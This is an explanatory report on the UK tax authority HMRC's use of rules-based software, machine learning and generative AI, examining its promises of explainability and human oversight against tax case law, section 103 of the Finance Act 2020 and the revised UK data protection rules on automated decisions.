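# Explainability, human oversight and ethics standards for government AI that affects citizens: the case of the UK tax authority

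## What does the UK tax authority promise about its AI?

HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the UK's tax authority, collects taxes and customs duties and pays Child Benefit. It deals with around 40 million individuals and 5.7 million businesses, whom it calls its "customers". In the year to March 2026 it raised £966.4 billion, according to HMRC's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025 to 2026* (2026). Computers have long done much of the routine work, and the VAT mainframe that HMRC retired that year was 50 years old. HMRC began using artificial intelligence (AI) more recently, and has given the public an assurance about it.

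An HMRC spokesperson told the trade publication Computer Weekly, for its article *Updating taxation* on generative AI (AI that produces text and other content), that where AI could affect customers, HMRC makes sure that the result is explainable, "has a human in the loop", and meets data protection, security and ethical standards. If a result is explainable, HMRC can tell a person why it came out as it did. A "human in the loop" is someone who reviews or approves the system's output before it takes effect. To meet the standards, HMRC would have to handle personal data lawfully, keep it safe, and hold its systems to a set of ethical principles.

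How much this covers depends on what HMRC counts as AI and what it counts as a decision.

### Rules, models and decisions

A rules-based system is software that applies conditions people wrote in advance. In *Artificial intelligence in automated decision-making in tax administration*, a 2024 paper for the Tax Law Review Committee of the Institute for Fiscal Studies, Kunal Nathwani gives a simplified example: if a taxpayer has not filed the 2023/24 return by 31 January 2025, charge a £100 penalty and send a notice. Anyone who can read the code can see why the system charged the penalty.

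A machine-learning model derives its rules from data. Programmers set an objective and feed the model a large number of past cases. In supervised learning, people have labelled those cases with the right answer, while in unsupervised learning the model looks for patterns in unlabelled cases. Nathwani gives the example of detecting tax evasion. A program of the "if X, then evasion" kind would fail because nobody could list every fact that points to evasion, and a fact that looks suspicious in one return may be innocent in another. A machine-learning model can pick up combinations of facts that no programmer thought of, but people may be unable to follow how it gets from input to output, in which case it is a black-box model.

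Nathwani uses the term AI roughly to mean machine learning, and HMRC seems to draw a similar line. According to Nathwani, in 2024 HMRC ran machine learning and rules-based systems in different parts of the organisation and used them in different areas. HMRC's privacy notice (HMRC, 2025) also covers automated decisions and AI under separate headings. Assurances about AI therefore do not necessarily cover a penalty issued by a rules-based system, though the person who receives it may see no difference.

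Software can also inform a decision without making it. HMRC's *VAT Return Analysis Tool*, a record published in December 2025, describes a decision-support tool that gathers up to seven years of a trader's data when an officer types in a VAT number. It separates the figures into a trend, a seasonal pattern and a remainder, then marks the values where the remainder is unusually large. About 5,500 officers have a licence, and they use the tool some 1,500 times a day. The officer still decides what to check and whether to assess more tax.

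Nathwani uses "automated decision-making" for any decision that a machine makes in whole or in part, even if an official reviews it later. HMRC's privacy notice uses the phrase only for decisions "without human intervention". The wider definition has the advantage of covering a risk score that determines which tax returns an officer checks.

Decisions differ in how much judgement the law requires. Nathwani draws examples from the Taxes Management Act 1970, the main statute on running income tax and capital gains tax. Some are mechanical, such as tracking whether people have notified HMRC that they owe tax (section 7) or have filed a return after HMRC told them to (section 8). Others are discretionary, meaning that an official must weigh circumstances or form an opinion. For example, an officer chooses whether to open an enquiry into a return (section 9A), and at the end states an opinion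 on whether the return needs amending (section 28A). Section 9ZB covers both kinds, since it lets an officer correct a sum that does not add up and also amend a return where the officer "has reason to believe" that something is wrong.

Nathwani argues that a rules-based system cannot properly exercise discretion, because its programmers would have to foresee every relevant circumstance and decide in advance how much weight to give each one. A machine-learning model does not require them to do this, which is why the arrival of machine learning matters for tax law. Section 103 of the Finance Act 2020 leaves it unclear whether a computer can, in law, have a "reason to believe" anything.

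### What HMRC runs and what it plans

Nathwani notes that as of 2024 HMRC had not published a comprehensive list of its automated systems, so information about them has to come from tribunal cases, annual reports, conference talks and suppliers' publicity.

The automatic notices and penalties are the best documented, because taxpayers have challenged them in tribunals since at least 2013. Programs pick out the people who meet the statutory conditions, calculate the penalty from facts such as the length of the delay, and send the notice. HMRC's privacy notice gives another example, changes to notices of coding, which set the tax code employers use to deduct tax from wages.

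HMRC built its data-matching system, Connect, in 2010 with the help of BAE Systems, a defence and technology company. Connect checks what taxpayers declare against data that HMRC holds or acquires from others, and looks for hidden links between people and organisations. Press reports say it holds 55 billion items, including Land Registry entries and flight sales, but Nathwani repeats this figure as unverified. Models use such data to produce risk scores, which estimate how likely a return or claim is to be wrong or fraudulent. Susan Cattell (2025) reports in *HMRC's plans for AI* that HMRC described to a stakeholder conference deep-learning models that turn many parameters into a single predictive score. Ian Robotham, a tax specialist quoted in Pinsent Masons' *UK firms warned following HMRC AI-powered tax crackdown*, says HMRC can now use AI on Connect's data to draw up a list of targets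 for investigation. The BBC's *HMRC using AI to scour suspected tax cheats' social media* reports that HMRC has confirmed it also uses AI to monitor social media posts, but only in criminal investigations.

Generative tools came later and spread quickly. HMRC issued 28,000 licences for Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, in 2025–26. It intends to extend access to 50,000 staff, according to Matt Wall's *How HMRC is building a world-class AI-driven tax system for the UK* (2026), an article published by Microsoft. In the same article, Dave Johnson, a senior HMRC official, says generative AI can summarise the information in complex cases. Copilot's uses include drafting letters and reports, and HMRC says compliance officers will use it in enquiries to analyse documents and flag discrepancies, according to Crowe's *HMRCs AI ambitions*. HMRC also piloted real-time summaries of phone calls in 2025–26.

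Such accounts cover only approved uses. Cattell describes a *Financial Times* report in which HMRC said it had not approved the use of generative AI to write to taxpayers about research and development tax credits, but others suggested that individual caseworkers might have used it anyway.

Ask HMRC Online, a digital assistant on the website, takes questions from people reading the guidance. GOV.UK Chat, a separate product, is a generative chatbot that draws on guidance from across government. The Government Digital Service is developing it with HMRC's support.

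HMRC's largest recent purchase is a ten-year, £175 million contract with the British firm Quantexa, announced in 2026. Quantexa will combine HMRC's data with other sources to spot fraud, correct honest mistakes, and trace payments made under the wrong reference number, according to Engadget's *The UK's tax authority is turning to AI to help identify fraud*. The company says people will check its findings.

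HMRC's AI agents, systems that carry out a series of steps with little supervision, were still mostly at the planning stage in mid-2026. At its 2025 conference, HMRC had listed case management as one use for them. In May 2026 Wall said the department was exploring how agents could automate its operations and was developing one to help staff summarise complaints. HMRC also plans an AI service to help traders with customs tariffs, from 2027–28, and a tool, announced in July 2025, to help caseworkers identify fraudulent documents.

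### Why governments automate

Much of the case for automation is about time. The VAT tool puts on one screen what officers used to collect from several systems, and no workforce could write every late-filing notice by hand. Automation should also save money on staff, as Nathwani points out, and it makes decisions more consistent: two people who file on the same day get the same penalty, whichever office holds their records. (A mistake in the rule reaches everybody just as consistently.)

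Machine learning can also find patterns that officials miss. Nathwani gives the example of halicin, an antibiotic that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology discovered using AI, which worked on bacteria resistant to all other known antibiotics. A tax authority hopes to find undeclared income in a similar way, and early enough to act. HMRC credits AI and advanced analytics with protecting or recovering £10 billion in 2025–26, a year in which its compliance work as a whole yielded £50.2 billion. The £10 billion includes the results of more ordinary data analysis, so we can't tell from it how much machine learning contributed. Nathwani wants much stronger legal safeguards but still supports automation in tax administration.

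### How the wording has changed

HMRC has worded its assurance differently over the years, and the scope of the promise varies with the wording. In a parliamentary answer on the website Parallel Parliament, the Treasury said that AI outputs were "validated with human oversight before being implemented", which covers every output. That answer dates from before September 2022, when the department was still Her Majesty's Revenue and Customs. The Computer Weekly statement, in an article whose newest figures are from 2023, applies only where AI could affect customers.

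HMRC's privacy notice, which tells people how it uses their data, changed too. In a copy from the pandemic years, HMRC promised not to make solely automated decisions with a significant impact on someone unless it had a lawful basis and notified them. HMRC added a section on AI on 29 August 2024, according to its log of changes. Tax Journal summarised that section as saying that AI would not replace human judgement and that customer service would always involve human agents. In May 2025 HMRC introduced a new AI section without the line about human agents. The new section promised explainable results and "human involvement" where AI could affect "customer outcomes", as well as compliance with HMRC's own data protection, security and ethical standards.

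A year later, in a short version of the notice, HMRC reduced all this to "transparency, human oversight, and compliance". Transparency is a different promise from explainability, because an authority can be open about using a model and still be unable to explain why the model selected a particular person. In June 2026 HMRC also revised the full notice's section on automated decisions to reflect the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025.

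HMRC's firmest and most recent promise is in its annual report of July 2026, which states that AI never replaces human judgement and that "final decisions are always made by experienced, trained caseworkers". This is hard to reconcile with its 2025 privacy notice, which told people what would happen "if we use AI to make an automated decision about you", including how to ask for a human review. Either HMRC has since ruled out such decisions, or "always" describes current practice, which could change. The promise also holds only if "AI" excludes rules-based software, since no caseworker makes the final decision on an automatic penalty. Even if caseworkers make every final decision, AI could still settle a good deal beforehand.

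### Three decisions

It is easier to judge whether the assurance holds for particular decisions than for AI in general. Three decisions in the tax system differ in the judgement they require and in the technology that might be used to make them.

**Decision A** is the fixed £100 penalty that a computer issues for a late tax return. Under Schedule 55 to the Finance Act 2009, a person owes this penalty if they miss the income tax return deadline. Once the return is three months late, a daily charge of £10 begins, for up to 90 days. At six months there is a further penalty of £300 or 5% of the tax due, whichever is higher. Only the amount of the twelve-month penalty depends on whether the taxpayer deliberately withheld information, which a computer cannot tell from the file.

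A points-based regime under the Finance Act 2021 is gradually replacing these rules. Taxpayers collect a point for each missed deadline and pay £200 when they reach two points for annual returns or four for quarterly ones. The regime has applied to VAT since January 2023. In April 2026 it began to apply to income tax for sole traders and landlords with income above £50,000, when HMRC also began requiring them to keep digital records and send quarterly updates. Most people who file an annual return remain under Schedule 55 for now. Under either regime, a rules-based system can make the decision by counting.

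**Decision B** is the selection of a return for enquiry after a model has given it a high risk score. Section 9A of the Taxes Management Act leaves this choice to HMRC's discretion, and HMRC says the score only supports the officer who makes it. Selection itself affects the taxpayer, because an enquiry can mean months of finding records and paying an adviser, even if the return turns out to be correct. It is doubtful whether selection counts as a "customer outcome" in the sense of the 2025 notice, and it is plainly not a "final decision" in the sense of the 2026 report. HMRC may therefore promise least in its newer wording about the step where machine learning probably has the most influence.

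**Decision C** is how much to reduce a penalty when a taxpayer comes forward. Someone who failed to tell HMRC that they owed tax faces a penalty under Schedule 41 to the Finance Act 2008, set as a share of the tax at risk. If they then make a disclosure, HMRC must cut the penalty to a level that "reflects the quality of the disclosure", though not below a statutory minimum. Judging quality is subjective, so two careful officers could disagree. No system HMRC has described makes this judgement. Generative AI could still affect it, because an officer who works from an AI summary of the case sees only a condensed version of the disclosure.

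## Does the law let a computer make a tax decision?

UK tax statutes give many powers to human officials. Under section 8 of the Taxes Management Act 1970, nobody has to file a return until they receive a notice "given to him by an officer of the Board", meaning an HMRC official. Under section 100, an officer sets certain penalties at the amount that "in his opinion, is correct or appropriate". These powers date from a time when officials worked on paper, and HMRC now exercises some of them by computer. If the law requires an officer to act and none did, the notice may be void, and so may any penalty that depends on it.

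Some taxpayers who argued that a computer is not an officer have won, and others have lost. Parliament has now largely settled that point, but the question of whether a computer can hold an opinion is still open.

### The cases before 2020

Keith Donaldson filed a paper return for 2010–11 six months and a day late. HMRC charged him £100, then £900 in daily penalties and a further £300. The daily penalties were the easiest to challenge, because Schedule 55 makes them payable only if "HMRC decide that such a penalty should be payable". According to the Upper Tribunal's *HMRC v Donaldson* (2014), HMRC had decided, before the scheme began, to charge every taxpayer who was late enough. Its computer then found the defaulters, calculated the penalties and produced the notices, and no official looked at individual cases.

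The First-tier Tribunal, where tax appeals start, heard Donaldson's case together with Robert Morgan's in 2013 and split on whether this amounted to a decision by HMRC. Judge Barbara Mosedale held that HMRC could decide in advance and have a computer carry out the decision. The other member, Richard Thomas, disagreed, but the judge's view prevailed under the tribunal's rules. Both taxpayers still escaped the daily penalties, because the tribunal found that HMRC had not given proper notice of them. The Upper Tribunal reversed that finding in Donaldson's case and left the ruling on the computer unchanged.

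In *Donaldson v HMRC* (2016), HMRC argued in the Court of Appeal that either its policy decision of June 2010 was the decision the statute required, or the computer made that decision when it issued the notice. The court accepted the first argument, so Donaldson lost because of a decision made by people at HMRC. It thought Parliament was unlikely to have wanted HMRC to consider each late taxpayer separately, since anyone with a reasonable excuse can escape the penalty. The court did not have to rule on the second argument, but the Master of the Rolls said he had "considerable doubts" about it.

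Tax Analysts (2018) reported that the barrister David Southern found it hard to see a blanket policy as a decision, unless HMRC may "substitute a rule where Parliament has appeared to confer a power".

HMRC did worse where the statute named an officer. In *Khan Properties* (2017), Judge Richard Thomas held that a human being had to impose a company's late-filing penalty under section 100. Mazars' *Company tax return late filing penalty must be issued by an individual* (2017) summarised the ruling for the accountancy firm's clients. A First-tier decision on the legal database BAILII also held that the officer in section 100 "is a real officer. It is not a computer." Thomas had confined his ruling to the company penalty, but in *Mooney-Hynes and Another v Revenue and Customs* (2018) the tribunal also struck out six-month and twelve-month penalties under Schedule 55, because no officer had determined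 them.

Other First-tier decisions, in the cases of Nigel Rogers and Craig Shaw, put notices to file in doubt by holding that a section 8 notice had to come from an identified officer. HMRC appealed, and the Upper Tribunal reversed both decisions in *Commissioners for HM Revenue and Customs v Nigel Rogers and Craig Shaw* on 30 December 2019. The notice must be issued under an HMRC officer's authority, so a police constable could not issue one, but it need not name the officer.

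HMRC's witnesses said that a team of officers writes the criteria for who must file, computers scan the database for people who meet them, officers check a sample of 200 cases, and a contractor posts the paper notices. The Upper Tribunal held that this was enough, because officers had decided the criteria and the computer only applied them.

### Section 103 of the Finance Act 2020

The government had announced legislation two months before that ruling. HMRC's *Automated Decisions* (2019), a technical note issued the same day as the announcement, described a modest measure. It would let a computer do what an officer could do, "whether automatically or not", for "certain functions". The note's list of these functions covered notices to file, corrections to returns and penalty determinations. "Nothing will change for taxpayers", HMRC promised. HMRC's *Income Tax automation challenges* (2020),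 a policy paper published the following March, likewise described routine tasks that computers carry out using "parameters set by HMRC".

Parliament enacted a wider provision in section 103 of the *Finance Act 2020* (2020), which lets HMRC do "anything capable of being done by an officer" under tax legislation, with or without a computer. The Act keeps the list of functions, but only as examples, and adds section 30A of the Taxes Management Act, which governs assessments to tax other than self-assessments. Whatever HMRC does under section 103 has the same effect as if an officer had done it, even where the law requires a particular kind of officer. The Act omits the phrase "whether automatically or not", so it refers to the use of a computer without specifying how much the computer may do alone.

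The section also counts as "always having been in force", except for taxpayers who had already won. If a court or tribunal ruled before 11 March 2020 that an act had no effect because no officer (or no officer of the right kind) had done it, that ruling stands unless it had been overturned by the start of that day. Everyone else with a similar case lost the argument, including people whose appeals were waiting to be heard.

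In the committee debate transcribed in TheyWorkForYou's *HMRC: exercise of officer functions* (2020), Jesse Norman, the Treasury minister in charge of the bill, said the backdating protected more than £100 billion of tax already collected. HMRC's policy paper put the effect on revenue at nil, presumably because it counted that money as secure. Alison Thewliss of the Scottish National Party asked what would protect taxpayers if HMRC automated discretionary decisions. Norman replied that he had commissioned work on the balance of powers between HMRC and taxpayers, and that the rule of law calls for "as little discretion as possible". He accepted that automating the exercise of a decision differs from giving a machine "the capacity to make a decision itself", but he did not promise that discretionary decisions would stay with officers.

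### What the Court of Appeal decided in Marano

The leading case on section 103 is the Court of Appeal's *Peter Marano v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2024). Marano did not file his 2012–13 return on time. HMRC assessed him as owing £5.7 million in tax and charged a late-filing penalty of £574,422 on top of some smaller ones. He challenged HMRC to prove that an officer had authorised the notice to file and the penalties, and HMRC could produce little more than a microfiche record and a screenshot.

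The First-tier Tribunal inferred that HMRC staff must have programmed the computer, since it was not credible that "some sort of artificial intelligence" had been running it in 2013. The Upper Tribunal rejected this inference as speculation and would have decided in Marano's favour under *Rogers and Shaw*. He lost only because Parliament had passed section 103 in the meantime. The Upper Tribunal considered that HMRC now had to prove only that the notice was its own, which Marano did not dispute.

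The Court of Appeal agreed. Lady Justice Asplin, with the agreement of the other two judges, read the word "anything" literally. She took "HMRC" to mean the department itself, because the section would be almost pointless if the word meant only its officers and commissioners. The exception for taxpayers who had already won supported this reading, since Parliament would not have needed it if HMRC still had to prove that an officer was involved.

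Asplin observed in this reasoning that HMRC can act only through individuals, whether or not they use computers. She wrote that the parties agreed that "HMRC do not have computers which make decisions themselves". She added that section 103 "is not intended to authorise the use of artificial intelligence".

Marano would have lost for the same reasons without that last remark about AI. Marano's notices came from an ordinary automated process, and nobody suggested that AI had produced them. Asplin had also said earlier in the judgment that the court was not concerned with whether section 103 would allow a process with no human involvement. The remark is therefore obiter, meaning that later courts may give it weight but do not have to follow it.

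The common ground was also limited to a fact about HMRC's computers. Nothing in the judgment shows that the two sides agreed on what section 103 means for AI, or even argued about it. Asplin did not define AI either.

It is unclear where she found the intention. Section 103 does not mention AI, and she placed "little or no weight" on the ministerial statements and explanatory notes. She most likely relied on the point that HMRC acts only through individuals. On that view, the section moves a power from the officer to the department without creating a new kind of decision-maker.

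Some practitioners have read the remark as a ruling. In *Q&A*, an article for *Taxation* magazine, David Whiscombe (2024) concluded that AI decision-making, "if it ever comes, will require further amendment of the law". That goes too far, because the court declined to consider fully automated decisions rather than forbidding them. Still, it would be risky for HMRC to ignore what three appeal judges agreed about this section of the law.

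No later decision is known to have applied or rejected the remark. The law reporters at ICLR described the issue in the case as whether HMRC had to prove an officer's involvement, without mentioning AI.

### Can a computer hold an opinion?

On a broad reading, section 103 covers anything an officer can do, including forming a judgement. Hannah Manning, Sophie Lloyd and Laura Jackson of the law firm Travers Smith took this view, with some alarm, in *Section 103: expanding the scope of automated decisions by HMRC?* (2020). They thought the section would let HMRC use AI to set penalties that depend on discretion, and pointed out that HMRC has no statutory duty to consult before automating more functions.

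The section's examples support them, including section 100, which refers to the officer's opinion, and section 9ZB, which has a "reason to believe" test. These were odd examples to choose if Parliament thought a computer could never meet such conditions. But both powers also have mechanical uses, such as correcting a sum or imposing a company's fixed late-filing penalty, and Norman had told MPs that the measure only ratified existing arrangements.

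The narrow reading relies on a view that Nathwani attributes to some computer scientists, that computers can only predict and infer, and so cannot have beliefs or opinions. If they are right, a decision that depends on an opinion may be open to challenge when AI makes it alone. The provision that HMRC's acts have the "same effect" as an officer's does not obviously prevent such a challenge. An officer who amended a return with no reason to believe it was wrong would be acting outside the power, so a computer's amendment with the same effect would be just as open to challenge.

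HMRC might answer that its staff hold the belief, because they decide in advance and let the computer carry out their decision, as in *Donaldson* and *Rogers and Shaw*. This argument works for rules-based software, because someone who writes "correct the total if the figures do not add up" has formed a view about every return that meets the condition.

Machine learning is harder to reconcile with the law, because staff do not choose the combination of facts that leads the model to flag a particular return. Nathwani argues that this makes the AI the primary decision-maker. HMRC could reply that if officers know a model is usually right above a certain score, they have a reason to believe that a high-scoring return is wrong. The main question is whether this kind of statistical reason is enough, and no court has ruled on it.

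*Donaldson* gives HMRC little support here. The court accepted a blanket decision about daily penalties because Parliament had dealt with individual circumstances elsewhere, through the reasonable-excuse defence. That reasoning doesn't apply to a statute that requires an opinion about one taxpayer's return. The broad reading is therefore persuasive for notices, calculations and fixed penalties, but much weaker for decisions that require an opinion.

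Automation could also reduce HMRC's existing powers. A discovery assessment lets HMRC claim tax after the normal enquiry period has ended, but not if it could reasonably have been expected to spot the shortfall in time from the information it had. Manning and her colleagues at Travers Smith suggest that as HMRC's software improves, tribunals may expect HMRC to notice more. They also doubt that HMRC could use AI to prove that a taxpayer was careless or acted deliberately, which it must do to assess tax after the ordinary four-year limit.

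### Should Parliament pass an enabling law?

Nathwani wants Parliament to give HMRC an express power to use AI. One reason is that, after *Marano*, HMRC cannot be sure that decisions made by AI would survive a challenge. The other reason is democratic. MPs passed section 103 on the assurance that it changed nothing, and Nathwani thinks that assurance no longer holds once a model replaces the officer as the main decision-maker. A new bill would let MPs debate the change openly. Nathwani also wants the Act to state where HMRC may not use AI and, as far as security allows, how its systems assign risk levels to taxpayers.

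One objection is that HMRC does not need the power for what it does now. Nathwani accepts that HMRC's risk tools arguably only assist officers, who still make the decisions. A statute would also have to define AI, and taxpayers and HMRC would argue about which software met the definition. Parliament could instead reduce the discretion in tax law, in keeping with Norman's preference, until ordinary rules-based software could apply the law.

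The more serious worry is that an enabling law might help only HMRC. Taxpayers can currently argue that HMRC has no power to let AI decide, and a law that only granted the power would remove that argument. Nathwani would therefore combine the power with enforceable safeguards, in the Act or in an HMRC AI Charter, but a government could legislate for the power without the safeguards. Section 103 changed from a closed list in HMRC's note to an open one in the Act.

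Germany has a narrower law. Section 88(5) of its Fiscal Code allows tax offices to use automated risk management systems to judge whether a case needs further investigation. At a minimum, officials must examine the cases the system flags and be able to select others themselves, enough cases must be chosen at random for a full check, and the authorities must regularly review whether the system is achieving its purpose. The random checks matter because an authority that investigates only high-scoring cases never finds out what its model misses. But the Code prohibits publishing details of the system where this could endanger fair and lawful taxation, so taxpayers may learn little about how it works. Nathwani considers the provision narrow, and it would not authorise AI to set a discretionary penalty.

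No UK Finance Act or Finance Bill of 2025 or 2026 appears to have changed the position. Tax Adviser's *Finance Bill* (2026) reports that MPs debated the scope of HMRC's powers during the 2025–26 Finance Bill, but that the professional bodies' concerns featured most prominently in the debate on registering tax advisers. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 changed the data protection rules on automated decisions, but those rules govern how HMRC may use personal data and do not give it a power it lacks under tax law.

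### The three decisions under current law

The law lets a computer issue **Decision A**, the £100 late-filing penalty. Nobody has to decide that the penalty should be payable, because liability follows from missing the deadline. HMRC must give a valid notice to file, assess the penalty and notify the taxpayer of it. Since *Marano*, a computer can do all three without HMRC having to prove that an officer was involved. HMRC must still show that it sent the notice to file, and its own computer log may not be enough if the taxpayer denies receiving one. Judgement is needed only if the taxpayer claims a reasonable excuse, because HMRC or a tribunal must then decide whether the excuse is good.

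**Decision B**, selecting a return for enquiry because of a high risk score, is lawful under current tax law if an officer actually chooses to open the enquiry. The score is a preparatory step, and HMRC's general responsibility for collecting and managing tax probably covers it. Section 103 would matter if HMRC let the model open enquiries itself. The section's wording seems wide enough to allow that, particularly as section 9A does not require the officer to believe that anything is wrong, but Asplin's remark suggests otherwise. The case is harder if an officer approves every high score without thinking. The enquiry notice would look the same as any other, and the taxpayer would struggle to prove that nobody had exercised the discretion.

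**Decision C**, reducing a penalty to reflect the quality of a disclosure, is the riskiest to leave to AI alone. Schedule 41 gives the task to "HMRC", so the decision does not need a named officer. But someone has to judge the particular disclosure, and HMRC cannot do that through a policy it adopted years earlier for all taxpayers. An officer may use an AI summary, since nothing in section 103 or the cases forbids it. But if the summary leaves out the facts that made the disclosure a good one, the officer will not have judged the disclosure itself, and the taxpayer would have grounds to say that HMRC had not done what Schedule 41 requires.

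## What does data protection law require of an automated decision?

Section 103 lets HMRC act by computer, but data protection law governs HMRC's duties to the person whose information the computer uses. The main rules are in the UK GDPR, which the UK adapted from the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, and in the Data Protection Act 2018. They protect only living individuals, so a sole trader can rely on them against HMRC but a limited company cannot.

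Parliament rewrote the rules on automated decisions in section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, which came fully into force on 5 February 2026. The new rules do not apply to decisions made before that date, as the lawyer Emma Erskine-Fox notes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. The old rules therefore still apply to a penalty that HMRC's computer issued in January 2026.

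### From Article 22 to Articles 22A to 22D

The old rule, reproduced in Fieldfisher's *Article 22*, gave people "the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision had legal effects for them or affected them to a similar degree. The rule did not apply if the decision was necessary for a contract, if the person had explicitly consented, or if domestic law required or authorised the decision and laid down safeguards. A tax authority would normally rely on the last exception. Under the safeguards in section 14 of the Data Protection Act, the authority had to tell the person in writing that the decision was solely automated. The person then had a month to ask the authority to reconsider it or to make a new decision that was not solely automated.

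Article 22A now defines when a decision is solely automated and when it is significant, although Parliament did not define "decision" itself. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision", and significant if it has a legal effect or a "similarly significant" one. Anyone judging whether the human involvement was meaningful must consider how far the decision depends on profiling, meaning automated processing that evaluates or predicts things about a person, such as their finances or reliability.

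**Article 22B** keeps a prohibition on fully automated significant decisions that rest even partly on special category data, which includes information about health, ethnicity, religion, political opinions and trade union membership. Such a decision is allowed only if one of two conditions is met. The first is that the person has explicitly consented to the use of all the data involved. The second is that there is a substantial public interest in using the data and the decision is either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law.

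HMRC holds this kind of data. A Gift Aid claim can reveal someone's religion, and an excuse for a late return often describes an illness. People can't freely refuse consent to a tax authority, so HMRC would have to show that the law required or authorised the decision. Section 103 may do that for ordinary software. For AI, Lady Justice Asplin's remark in *Marano* would again be a problem for HMRC, this time in a data protection case.

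Article 22C sets out the safeguards for significant decisions that are based on personal data and made solely by automated means. The controller (the organisation responsible for the data, here HMRC) must give the person information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. These duties cover decisions made "by or on behalf of" the controller, so HMRC could not avoid them by paying a supplier to run the model.

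In a draft guidance chapter called *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, describes how it expects the safeguards for automated decision-making (ADM) to work. The information given to the person has to concern the particular decision, so a general passage in a privacy notice is not enough. Representations let the person add facts that the system missed. Human intervention is a review after the decision, at the person's request, by someone who can change the outcome. It differs from human involvement, which comes before the decision and, if it is meaningful, takes the decision outside Article 22C. The organisation must act on a request within a month, or three months if the request is complex.

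**Article 22D** lets the Secretary of State adjust the rules through regulations that both Houses of Parliament must approve. Ministers can declare that a particular arrangement does or does not count as meaningful human involvement, or that a type of decision does or does not have a "similarly significant" effect. They can also add safeguards and specify how the existing ones must operate, but they cannot use that power to amend Article 22C. The power to declare which effects are significant does not cover legal effects, so ministers could not use it to declare that tax penalties are insignificant. But they could declare that a light check by an official is meaningful involvement, and the safeguards would then no longer apply to decisions checked in that way.

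### The ICO's three-step test

*What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), another chapter of the ICO's draft, reduces the new articles to three questions. The safeguards apply only if the answer to all three is yes.

*Is the system making a decision about a person?* The ICO defines a decision broadly as a conclusion or outcome, reached after consideration or analysis, that may influence what happens next or engage someone's rights. This excludes systems that only apply a rule a human has already set. For example, a till that rejects certain payment cards is applying the shop's decision about which cards to accept. But a lettings platform makes a decision itself when it analyses someone's rental history and payment behaviour and then blocks them from a property.

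*Is the decision significant?* The ICO's examples of legal effects include determining tax liabilities and issuing a penalty, fine or charge. For similarly significant effects, it tells organisations to consider the impact on things such as a person's finances, job, housing, reputation and access to essential services. If a decision may affect some people badly and others hardly at all, the organisation should apply the safeguards to everyone unless it is confident that it can tell the two groups apart.

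A decision is solely automated unless a person is actively involved before it takes effect. Designing the system does not count, and neither does spot-checking, because some decisions will go unchecked. The ICO sets a stricter test than tax law does. By that test, the officers in *Rogers and Shaw* had no meaningful involvement in any notice to file outside the sample they checked.

The ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026) advises organisations to consider the three questions together, because an organisation that misidentifies the decision may look for human involvement in the wrong place. For example, HMRC could point out that a caseworker settles the final tax bill, when the decision that matters to the taxpayer is whether to investigate them, and that decision is automated using a model.

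### The unfinished guidance and the statutory code

The ICO's guidance on the current law is still a draft. The ICO published it on 31 March 2026 and consulted until 29 May. It had planned a final version for spring 2026, but by July its list of guidance in development, on a page called *Technology*, gave the date as "Winter 2026". The final version had not appeared by late November, when the Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up* still described the guidance as forthcoming. The previous guidance is final but covers an article that Parliament has replaced. The ICO says it will withdraw that guidance once it has finished the new version.

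Since 12 May 2026, regulations (SI 2026/425) have required the regulator to prepare a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decision-making (Arnold & Porter, *The ICO's new statutory duty to produce an AI code of practice*, 2026). The code will carry more weight than guidance because section 127 of the Data Protection Act requires courts, tribunals and the regulator to take a code into account where it is relevant, although breaching it is not in itself unlawful. Either House of Parliament can stop the regulator from issuing the code.

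The ICO has not announced a publication date. It included the code in its work for 2026/27, and Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) still called it forthcoming on 9 November. Two weeks later William Malcolm (2026), in *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers*, a blog post for the ICO, promised guidance on AI agents by spring 2027 but gave no date for the code. Since the ICO intends the draft guidance to inform the code, the code will probably come later than the final guidance. (The ICO was due to become the Information Commission on 30 September 2026, with the same functions. Its own publications have gone on using the old initials.)

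### When the score is the decision

Organisations often split a decision between a model that produces a score and a person or another organisation that acts on it. The leading case on this is the SCHUFA judgment, which the Court of Justice of the European Union gave in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a bank a score for a woman who wanted a loan, and the bank turned her down. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA outlined its method but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that the bank, not SCHUFA, had made the decision.

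The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to a refusal. SCHUFA's view would have left a gap in the law, because the bank that made the decision did not have the information, and SCHUFA, which did, would not have counted as making a decision.

UK courts may take this judgment into account, but EU rulings made after 2020 do not bind them. The judgment also interprets the old Article 22, which no longer applies in the UK. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Luis Rijo, 2026) explains that the old article still applies in the EU.

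A UK court would more likely treat the final step as the decision and ask whether a human was meaningfully involved in it. Article 22A supports this approach because it makes reliance on profiling a factor in judging human involvement. One of the ICO's draft examples also supports it. In that example, an insurer scores drivers from their social media posts and bases their premiums on the scores. The ICO describes the first step as profiling and the second as the automated decision.

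The two approaches often lead to the same result. If an official approves whatever the model recommends, the decision is solely automated under UK law, and the score would probably count as a decision under SCHUFA. The approaches differ when an official considers each case properly but still gives the score great weight. The EU court's reasoning could then make the score itself a decision, whereas under Article 22A the official's involvement might well be enough to prevent the decision from being solely automated. The gap that worried the court is also less of a problem at HMRC, which both calculates the scores and acts on them, so a taxpayer can ask the same organisation about either step.

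### Lawful basis, data minimisation and impact assessments

HMRC needs a lawful basis for using personal data, whether or not a human is involved in the decision. The ICO explains the options in *How do we carry out ADM lawfully?* (2026). Consent is unsuitable because of the imbalance of power between HMRC and taxpayers. Public authorities cannot rely on "legitimate interests" when performing their tasks, and Article 22B bars solely automated significant decisions that rely on "recognised legitimate interests", a set of purposes approved in advance. That leaves public task, which covers the exercise of official authority. The authority must have a basis in law, but HMRC does not need specific legal authority for each way it uses data, according to the ICO's *Public task*.

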